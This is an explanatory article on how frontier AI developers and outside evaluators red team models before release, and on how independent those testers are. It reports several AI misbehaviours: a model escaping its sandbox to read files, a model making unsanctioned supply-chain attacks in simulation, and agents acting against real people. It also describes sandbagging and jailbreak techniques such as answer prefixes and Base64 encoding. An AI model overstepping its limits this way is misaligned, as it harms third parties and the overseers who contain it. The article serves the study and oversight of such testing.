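# Red teaming of frontier AI models before release

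## What red teaming a frontier model means

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system, with its owner's permission, to find failures before real attackers do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Before a release, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attack their own models and invite outsiders to do the same, including paid specialists, non-profit evaluators and government institutes. The attackers look for dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking, and for ways around the protections against misuse. Their findings can lead to a repair, a delay, a restricted release or no change, and the public learns of them mostly from the developer's own report.

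### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having independent evaluators probe classified systems as an adversary would. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon also set up a different kind of red team to dispute the prevailing view inside its own organisation.

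AI developers adopted red teaming more as a way to break into systems than as a way to dispute the decisions behind them. Majumdar and colleagues regret this and argue that a red team should question a system from its inception, including whether anyone needs to build it. They think companies that only test a finished model miss the point of the exercise. Their complaint is fair as history, but developers now use the narrower practice before releasing models.

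OpenAI's GPT-4 is an early example of red teaming a language model. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) records that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and engaged more than 50 of them, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times. Each tester had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, which would put the whole effort at between 500 and 2,000 hours, and most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound. OpenAI used such findings to retrain the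 model before its launch in March 2023.

The choice of testers shaped what they could find. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a background in higher education or industry. Roya Pakzad, who tested in both English and Farsi, told Murgia that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, a flaw that a team testing only in English would have missed.

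### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at particular moments, so a tester always attacks one of several versions. Developers can also prepare variants for different purposes. A helpful-only model, for example, is trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that testers can measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.

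The public version of a model has safeguards: refusal training, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account controls. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations that differ in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is the version for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 routes certain requests about biology or hacking to an older, weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete them.

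A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a jailbreak attack in three steps. The attacker starts with a plainly harmful request. A transformation then disguises or reinforces it, for example by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or rewriting the request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. Finally, a judge, either a person or another program, decides whether the response counts as a success. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

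A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which model abilities require which safeguards before release. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A system card is the developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually published on the day of release.

### Five neighbouring practices

| Practice | Who sets the question | Who attacks | What comes out |
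|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Usually the developer, often leaving testers free to follow leads | Staff, outside experts or an attacking model | Examples of failures and the inputs that caused them |
| Evaluation | The designer of the test | Often nobody; a fixed set of tasks or prompts runs against the model | A repeatable result, usually a score |
| Penetration test | The system's owner, who names targets and a goal | Security specialists | A list of holes in networks and software |
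| Audit | A standard, a law or the company's own claims | Nobody need attack; auditors inspect records, systems and staff | A conclusion with a stated degree of confidence |
| Bug bounty | The company, through published rules | Anyone who meets the rules | Single reports, with payment for valid ones |
| Uplift study | Researchers, who choose a task | Nobody need attack; participants try the task with or without the model | The difference the model made |

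Of these, evaluation is the hardest to distinguish from red teaming, because red teaming often leads to evaluations. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4. Testers discovered that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as Base64. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether one model could encode a text and another decode it, which made it easy to test again for what the open-ended search had found.

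Red teamers also increasingly report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such rates often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and a tester records a success when any of k independent attempts works, the expected rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 per cent and k at 100, that is about 63 per cent. Two teams could therefore report 1 per cent and 63 per cent for the same attack on the same model, and both be right. One working jailbreak is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, but comparing two rates makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity, under the same conditions and definition of success, and if the prompts and the judge measure it properly.

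In computer security, penetration tests and red team exercises differ partly in that defenders expect the first but get no warning of the second. By that standard, much pre-release work on AI models looks more like penetration testing, since the developer arranges the attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) instead proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, which could give it formal rules of engagement and a habit of imitating realistic adversaries. The paper adds that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. A developer who could correct faulty code after a penetration test may only be able to respond to a jailbreak with a filter that makes it harder to repeat.

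An audit has a wider object than either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. An auditor might commission a red team, or might simply check that the company ran the one it advertised. (The same authors use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a system, a sense so broad that red teaming falls inside it.)

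Bug bounties differ from red teaming mainly in who can take part and in how they are paid, since the company pays for valid reports rather than hours worked. Uplift studies test whether an answer extracted by a jailbreak would help anyone do harm they could not have done already, which the jailbreak alone does not show.

### Where the definitions conflict

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways OpenAI works with outside assessors. In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to an early checkpoint and reaches its own conclusion about a particular ability. For GPT-5, these evaluations included deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI did its own measuring. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because the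 main test was to retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few outsiders have the infrastructure for that. The reviewers' recommendations changed the final procedure. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgements in structured surveys.

OpenAI keeps red teaming separate from all three. It says red teaming stress-tests particular safeguards in fine detail and supplies data for building evaluations, whereas expert probing informs a judgement about what the model can do. The distinction makes sense, since a biologist working with a helpful-only model has no refusals to get past. It is less clear in practice, because outside organisations testing GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks worked on versions both with and without safeguards.

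Older usage was much wider. In *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, defined the term as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Capabilities are squarely inside that definition. One of the Forum's case studies is Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts, who spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 assessing whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. OpenAI's 2025 scheme would file most of that under expert probing, although Anthropic also taught the experts to jailbreak the model, which looks like red teaming on anyone's account. The GPT-4 exercise is another of the Forum's cases, and it straddles the line in the same way. (The Forum counts 41 experts in it, against the system card's "more than 50".)

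OpenAI's use of the term has also changed. In November 2024, its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described the practice as "using people or AI to explore a new system's potential risks", and Ahmad and colleagues, writing for the company on the same day, listed specialist knowledge and independent assessment among its aims. A year later, the company had moved both aims into categories other than red teaming. People who do the work also disagree about what it means. In interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms spoke of simulating adversaries to detect technical risks, while a risk manager described testing in advance to keep the AI from producing harmful content.

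These differences in usage matter mainly because the phrase also serves as reassurance. OpenAI conceded as early as the GPT-4 system card that "red team" caused confusion and risked giving false assurance, but kept the term for simplicity. All these usages involve trying, with the owner's consent, to make a system fail or do harm. Readers have to find out each time whether the target was the model's abilities or its safeguards.

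### The last weeks before a release

Developers usually start with a candidate checkpoint, test it internally, have outsiders test it, fix problems, decide whether to release it, and publish a system card. One example of this process is OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026.

A developer first picks a checkpoint that it might ship. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing an early version without safeguards reveals the underlying risk, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. Internal tests of ability come next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test,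 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Based on these results and expert-led assessments, OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. Under OpenAI's framework, that level called for stronger safeguards.

Staff and outsiders then attack those safeguards, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find by retraining the model to refuse or by adding filters. Anthropic's process for Fable 5 was similar. A company executive told Axios that the model went through internal evaluations, internal red teaming and external adversarial testing. Developers also need to check their fixes. OpenAI ran regression tests on Astra, repeating jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Filters and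 monitoring were left to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent.

The steps overlap. On September 1, OpenAI stated in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release and that a new wave of red teaming was under way. Two days later, the model had been released, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that new rounds of automated attacks were complete.

The developer decides whether and how to release a model by weighing the evidence against its own framework. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities, and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It still published a system card. System cards can include outsiders' findings as well as the developer's own. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an external partner had seen the related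 Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. The card also included Anthropic's own rating of the incident as low severity.

### Two borderline cases

Red teaming may also include attacks carried out by a model rather than a person. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an internal model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It specialises in prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. During training, the attacker earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, while a group of defending models earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers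 on the same set. It also got a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

Automated red teaming meets the definition, which does not require a human attacker. It can also produce ordinary red-teaming findings. In December 2025, OpenAI described a security update to its Atlas browser agent that followed from a new class of attacks uncovered by internal automated red teaming. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks as training material for new models. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure is an evaluation score, and a flattering one, because the model was trained to resist that attacker. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker using different methods.

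The other case is an expert who only reads a model's output and scores its usefulness. This is not red teaming, because the expert isn't trying to make anything fail. OpenAI's biology panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 are harder to classify. Their members devised their own scenarios from start to finish, tried them on a helpful-only model, which is built to refuse nothing, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. The Forum's definition of red teaming covers this work, but OpenAI's does not. OpenAI's narrower label is safer here because a reader who learns that biologists "red teamed" a model will probably assume that its safeguards held up against them, which this exercise did not test.

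## Who tests, and what makes a tester independent

How much to trust a red-teaming result depends partly on who the testers were and what they stood to lose by reporting bad news. Developers use six kinds of tester before a release: their own staff, individual experts, specialist organisations, non-profit evaluators, government institutes and the public. Each offers something the others lack, but all depend on the developer for at least their access to the model.

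### From staff to the public

Internal teams do most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a two-stage process in which a developer's staff assess what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, with outsiders supporting either stage. Staff can test each checkpoint as it appears, and they have the computing power for experiments such as retraining gpt-oss. They also know the company's systems. A staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Some of the holes would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) by Charnock, Williams and colleagues. However, staff lack distance from the company. Companies sometimes call an internal audit department independent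 because it works apart from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues reject that use of the word.

Individual experts, like the chemists and lawyers who tested GPT-4, know what works in practice in their own field. A biologist can tell whether a protocol would work in a real laboratory, which a fixed test may miss. But these experts are also the least independent of the outside testers, because the developer recruits them and decides which version of the model they see.

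Specialist organisations keep a team and a set of tests from one model to the next. The security company Irregular published an assessment of GPT-5, and Gray Swan, also a security company, hosts public competitions in breaking AI models. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, maintains the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the outside tests OpenAI used for GPT-5.

Unlike a panel hired for one release, SecureBio has a stock of private tests to protect, and a test loses its value once a developer has trained on it. SecureBio therefore shares some tasks with no outside body. It regularly compares a model's performance on those tasks with its performance on the rest, since a mismatch may mean that the other tasks have leaked. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make a leak easier to trace, and gives developers only summary statistics so that they cannot see which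 tasks to work on.

Non-profit evaluators can use donations to study questions that no developer has commissioned. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable AI agents, and says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research. Apollo Research, known for its work on models that deceive their overseers, published a report on OpenAI's o1. OpenAI let several outside organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can expose sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

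A public competition brings in people whom recruiters might not think to ask. The organiser sets a target and a prize, and entrants choose their own methods. Competitions are better suited to attacking safeguards than to measuring dangerous capabilities, because few developers would give strangers a helpful-only model.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) test models for their governments. US CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these voluntary agreements, it would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies to research risks and ways to reduce them.

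The institute took its present name in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new brief that month. According to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the institute, it was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. The brief does not give it the power to make an unwilling company hand over a model. OpenAI was working with both institutes in November 2025, and listed that work separately from its paid third-party assessments.

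The institutes have an advantage over private firms because governments can assign people with security clearances to the testing. Judging whether a model has given correct help with a nuclear weapon requires knowledge, much of which states keep secret. A private firm might record that the model gave a confident, detailed answer but be unable to tell whether it was right. Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding kind of audit to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information. However, results that depend on secret knowledge are hard to check, so outsiders may have to trust the institute.

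A publicly funded tester can be independent of the developer, but not of the government. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and neither institute can promise that. CAISI takes part in an international network of government bodies, and NIST gives "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of that participation. That aim may be sensible for a government, but it isn't neutral. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country could also have reasons to soften criticism of their models.

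### Five conditions of independence

A tester's independence depends on who chooses the tester, who pays, who sets the question, who controls the conclusions, and who can end the relationship. A tester can be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

Developers usually choose who tests their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they decide who gets access and in what form. Even a law that requires outside testing can leave that choice to the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, but the developer still hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry that companies may shop for a favourable auditor. They recommend standard terms of engagement, since developers and evaluators now mostly negotiate each contract separately and in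 confidence. Sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was.

A fee that depends on the result plainly compromises an evaluator's independence, and is easy to forbid. Even a fixed fee can do so if the evaluator could not stay open without it.

It matters who chooses what to measure, because a tester who only repeats the developer's measurement may confirm the result without checking whether the developer measured the right thing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics, methods of drawing out an ability and threshold for success. By that standard, the same organisation is more independent when it conducts one of OpenAI's independent evaluations than when it conducts one of OpenAI's methodology reviews.

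A tester who reaches a conclusion freely may still need permission to publish it. OpenAI's contracts require written approval before publication, whereas SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and wording in its public reports.

A developer can usually end its relationship with an evaluator by not offering it the next model. Evaluators can also refuse work, and SecureBio reserves the right to decline a job if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. But evaluators have more to lose, because they cannot do pre-release work without access to unreleased models, while a developer can look for another tester.

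### AEF-1 and the forum behind it

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that describes itself as working in the public interest. Speakers at its launch included people from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, and AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing frontier developers. The forum's first standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), dates from December 2025. SecureBio, a member that helped develop the standard, has explained how it applies each part.

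| Condition in AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests versions as close as possible to the one due for release; asks for versions without safety filters or safety training; reports publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Minimal conflicts of interest | Takes no payment that depends on results; discloses funding, or the lack of it; gives developers no organisational or financial control over its research |
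| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports |
| Transparent methods and results | Discloses the tests, tools, settings and model versions it used, and how long it had access |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous material and protected intellectual property; refuses redactions meant to hide bad results; states whether any redaction affects its conclusions |

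AEF-1 sets minimum requirements, and it allows the company under test to pay the evaluator. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without funding. Its account of AEF-1 doesn't cover who picks the evaluator or who can end the relationship, and developers have most of the power over both. That may be because evaluators wrote the standard, and they can bind themselves far more easily than they can bind OpenAI or Google. But evaluators also have an interest in rules that they can easily meet.

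In 2026 the forum also published minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions and want such evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess. The requirement on commercial ties is stricter than a ban on fees that depend on results.

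### Four hard cases

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. Payment never depends on the result, which is the most basic condition for a paid assessor's independence. Offering compensation also lets assessors without a rich donor afford to take part. The policy rules out paying for a favorable result, but it does little to address the incentive to please OpenAI in the hope of future work, because OpenAI still selects and pays the assessors and decides whether to use them again.

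METR is stricter. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Most of METR's funding now comes from donations, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

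METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, who meter the use of their models in tokens. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer broke with METR, it would therefore lose tools it works with as well as models it studies.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with AI companies shaped its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although none of the four companies covered (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had a right to approve the text. METR offered companies a "silent exit", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

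METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons is a larger concession, since a regulator or a customer might want them. METR's need for access was enough to cause this restraint, since no company was paying METR or could veto its text.

Microsoft red teamed GPT-5, but it is also a major investor in OpenAI and sells products built on its models. It has strong reasons both to find flaws before its own customers do and to want GPT-5 to succeed. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading an audit of it, which would rule out Microsoft, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold in the company.

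A tester's independence matters much more when the results are reassuring than when they are alarming. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, but its red teaming of OpenAI's models can still be useful. If Microsoft's testers found a working jailbreak, OpenAI could confirm it by running it again. But if they reported that the model had resisted their attacks, readers would have to trust that they had tried hard and reported everything they found.

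Some evaluators have several developers as clients. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, lists on its *Support us* page model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Having several clients is generally better than having one, because the evaluator can survive losing any one of them. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from frontier developers would need seven of them to keep each below 15 per cent and eleven to keep each below 10 per cent.

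There are few frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold for AI may have to be higher. Income from outside frontier AI would make an evaluator less dependent on these developers. Developers also worry that a shared evaluator will let one company's secrets reach another. A firm that sells advice or safeguards as well as tests may end up judging its own work, however many clients it has.

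### Repeat business and the proposed remedies

The general argument against the present system is that evaluators who hope for another contract will soften their findings, even if nobody asks them to. An evaluator only has to suspect that a harsh report will lose it the next job or access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to ban fees that depend on the results. Charnock and colleagues add that close relationships with a developer's staff can have the same effect.

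The supporting evidence comes mostly from accountancy. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite research on financial auditing that found incentives of this kind biased results in management's favour. They also cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the American energy company whose books it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. The Enron case is most relevant to evaluators that sell other services to the companies they test. The broader research is a better comparison for those that only test, and METR's account suggests that some of the same pressure exists in AI even without fees.

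The argument against strict independence rules is that few people can do this work and somebody has to pay them. Barnes observed that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, especially given the salaries AI companies offer. Many experts already hold shares in a frontier developer, and since many of these companies are private, a former employee may be unable to sell at short notice. Excluding all such people could leave too few qualified testers. Koivula and Tlaie, who criticize direct payment from developers, concede that philanthropy has been unpredictable and too small to support the field. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000.

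This is a good argument for paying evaluators, but it does little to justify letting the company under test choose them. Most proposed remedies are meant to keep evaluators funded while making them less dependent on the company.

Rotation means replacing the evaluator, or the individuals doing the work, after a set period, as the rules for auditors of listed British companies require. It limits how familiar evaluators become with the developer's staff, but each new team has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and rotation is possible only if there are enough teams. When there are too few, Charnock and colleagues suggest that others in the evaluator's organization who have not worked alongside the developer's staff should periodically review the findings.

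Cooling-off periods make evaluators wait before joining a company they have evaluated, to address the conflict of interest that arises when they hope to be hired there. Brundage and colleagues want the wait to apply in both directions, so that a developer's former employees do not immediately evaluate their old colleagues. These waits limit people's career options, which makes recruitment harder. Brundage and colleagues would still let a recent employee do a specific technical task under someone else's lead. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could then be a front for the person doing the real work, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

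Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy to adopt now, and it doesn't exclude anyone with expertise. An evaluator states its funding, its staff's shareholdings and any other ties, ideally in a public register, so that readers can give its findings less weight where they see a conflict. SecureBio already discloses its funding in every public report. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and readers have no obvious way to work out how much it changed the result.

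A pooled fund would go furthest toward making testers independent. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. At the prices Brundage and colleagues give, $10 million would buy between 16 and 33 limited audits.

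An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to address the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. The plan would also rotate testers, give them a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanction companies that retaliate. Those sanctions would be hard to enforce in a voluntary scheme, because a company could stop contributing. The fund would settle who chooses the tester and who pays, but it could not make a developer hand over an unreleased model to a tester it disliked.

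## Deciding what is tested

Before testing starts, someone has to decide its scope, which is what testers will look for and under what conditions. The scope includes the threat (who attacks, with what skill and what aim), the domain, such as biology or hacking, and the version of the model. It also includes whether the model's safeguards are on, which tools the model can use, how much effort testers put in, and what counts as success. Two careful teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they differed on one of these points.

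### OpenAI's four design steps

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI plans an outside red-teaming campaign:

1. Choose the testers, according to the open questions about the model and the threats to consider.
2. Decide which versions of the model they will use.
3. Give them an interface, instructions and a format for recording what they find.
4. Sort the results and turn some of them into repeatable evaluations.

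The choice of testers ideally starts from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, hacking and power-seeking by the model. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misleading pictures and bias mattered more. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen early results and know which abilities to expect. Outside experts can add areas later.

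The interface also affects what testers can do. Programmatic access lets them run prompts in bulk, while the finished product lets them see how an ordinary user would encounter the model. Testers usually record each prompt and response with a category, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating.

The four steps do not specify how much effort to put into a test or what counts as success. That is tolerable when experts are exploring by hand, since they can often recognise a worrying answer, but it is a bigger gap in tests of agents, which may work on one task for hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate across ten long attack scenarios was 59 per cent, but that it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten. The average is useful for estimating how dependable the model would be for an attacker, and the nine in ten is more relevant to a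 defender who fears a single break-in.

### Ability, safeguards and unprompted behaviour

Testers may want to know what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. *Best Practice*, written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, treats these as separate kinds of test. It also advises evaluators to define what they will measure and leave out before they begin, because that definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

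To find out what a model can do, testers need to remove its refusals and give it good tools and plenty of time. For example, OpenAI's released gpt-oss model scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After OpenAI retrained the model to comply and to improve at biology, it beat the human expert baseline on the same questions.

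A test of safeguards needs the version the developer intends to ship, with its filters and monitoring running, and a tester trying to get past them. In its cyber jailbreak evaluations of Astra, for example, OpenAI counted refusals and measured hacking skill separately.

To test for unprompted behaviour, the tester must not ask for it. A model that attacks a computer on instruction has shown that it is able to, whereas an attack during another task is evidence about the model's tendencies. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulation is safer for such tests, since agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. A helpful-only model would be a poor choice because the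 training that removed its refusals may also have changed how it behaves when left alone.

### How safety frameworks steer the choice

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The wording of its thresholds affects both what is tested and how. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating known biological threats, so testers need to imitate novices. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A test with a planted weakness and a list of hints could not show whether a model meets either criterion.

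Government testers have chosen similar subjects. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists chemical, biological and cyber misuse among the institute's priorities, along with autonomous systems that might escape human oversight. The institute picked risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially those where government has special expertise. It also included effects on society, such as manipulating beliefs, and has since studied flattery, persuasion and election information.

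These subjects are only part of what a red team could examine. The appendix to Ahmad and colleagues' paper lists 16 areas, including privacy, medicine, law, elections, bias in hiring and lending, and emotional attachment to a model. None of these is a tracked category in OpenAI's framework. Developers test some neglected areas, but often with methods that take less work. For hate speech, self-harm and personal data, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores from standard sets of requests, with another model grading the responses.

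There is a good case for having scarce experts test for catastrophic risks first. A mistake about a biological weapon could kill many people and be impossible to undo, while a developer can often correct biased legal advice after release. But less dramatic failures may reach many more users, and a framework offers no protection against a danger its writers did not think of. A model that stays below every threshold has passed tests on only three subjects, which does not show that it is safe in general.

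### Open-ended probing and fixed lists

Once the subject is chosen, testers can explore freely or work through a fixed list of forbidden requests that the developer supplies. UK AISI uses two kinds of probing. In scenario-based probing, an expert tries to get help with specified steps, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts from an aim like "make a lot of money" and sees how far the model gets.

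Free exploration can turn up failures that nobody had thought to forbid. Red teamers testing GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Testing a list of forbidden requests would not have caught this, because the user had not requested anything forbidden. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI has to decide after a campaign whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, whether to write a new one.

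Free exploration leaves gaps in coverage. UK AISI found that expert red teaming takes more effort than automated testing, covers fewer areas and usually tries each scenario only once. Even if six experts find nothing, a seventh might find a problem. Comparing two models is also hard when the testers followed different leads.

A developer can run a fixed list of requests on every checkpoint and easily compare the results. However, the list only measures compliance with the rules its writers had in mind, on the kinds of request they included. It also becomes less useful as models improve. On OpenAI's standard set for non-violent illicit advice, the larger gpt-oss model gave no unsafe answers. On a newer set, with longer conversations closer to real use, graders marked about 31 per cent of its answers in the equivalent category as unsafe. OpenAI said in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model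 Card* that recent models did so well on the older set that it no longer gave a useful signal, and that it planned to stop publishing the set.

Adding known jailbreaks to the list of tests helps, but the list can't include jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. It makes sense to explore first, then turn the discoveries into a list while continuing to explore. If a developer gives outside testers only its list, they can check its existing work but not search for problems it missed.

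### How conditions decide the result

Testers who agree on what to measure can still get different results if they set different computing budgets. UK AISI warned in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) that tests with low computing limits can seriously understate what agents can do. The institute measured budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It measured capability as a cyber time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

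Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a cap on tokens cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. An agent may then fail only because it ran out of tokens. No model that the institute tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. About 8 per cent of the institute's narrower cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

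AISI recommends reporting a curve of performance against token budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The choice of budget also distorts the apparent pace of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

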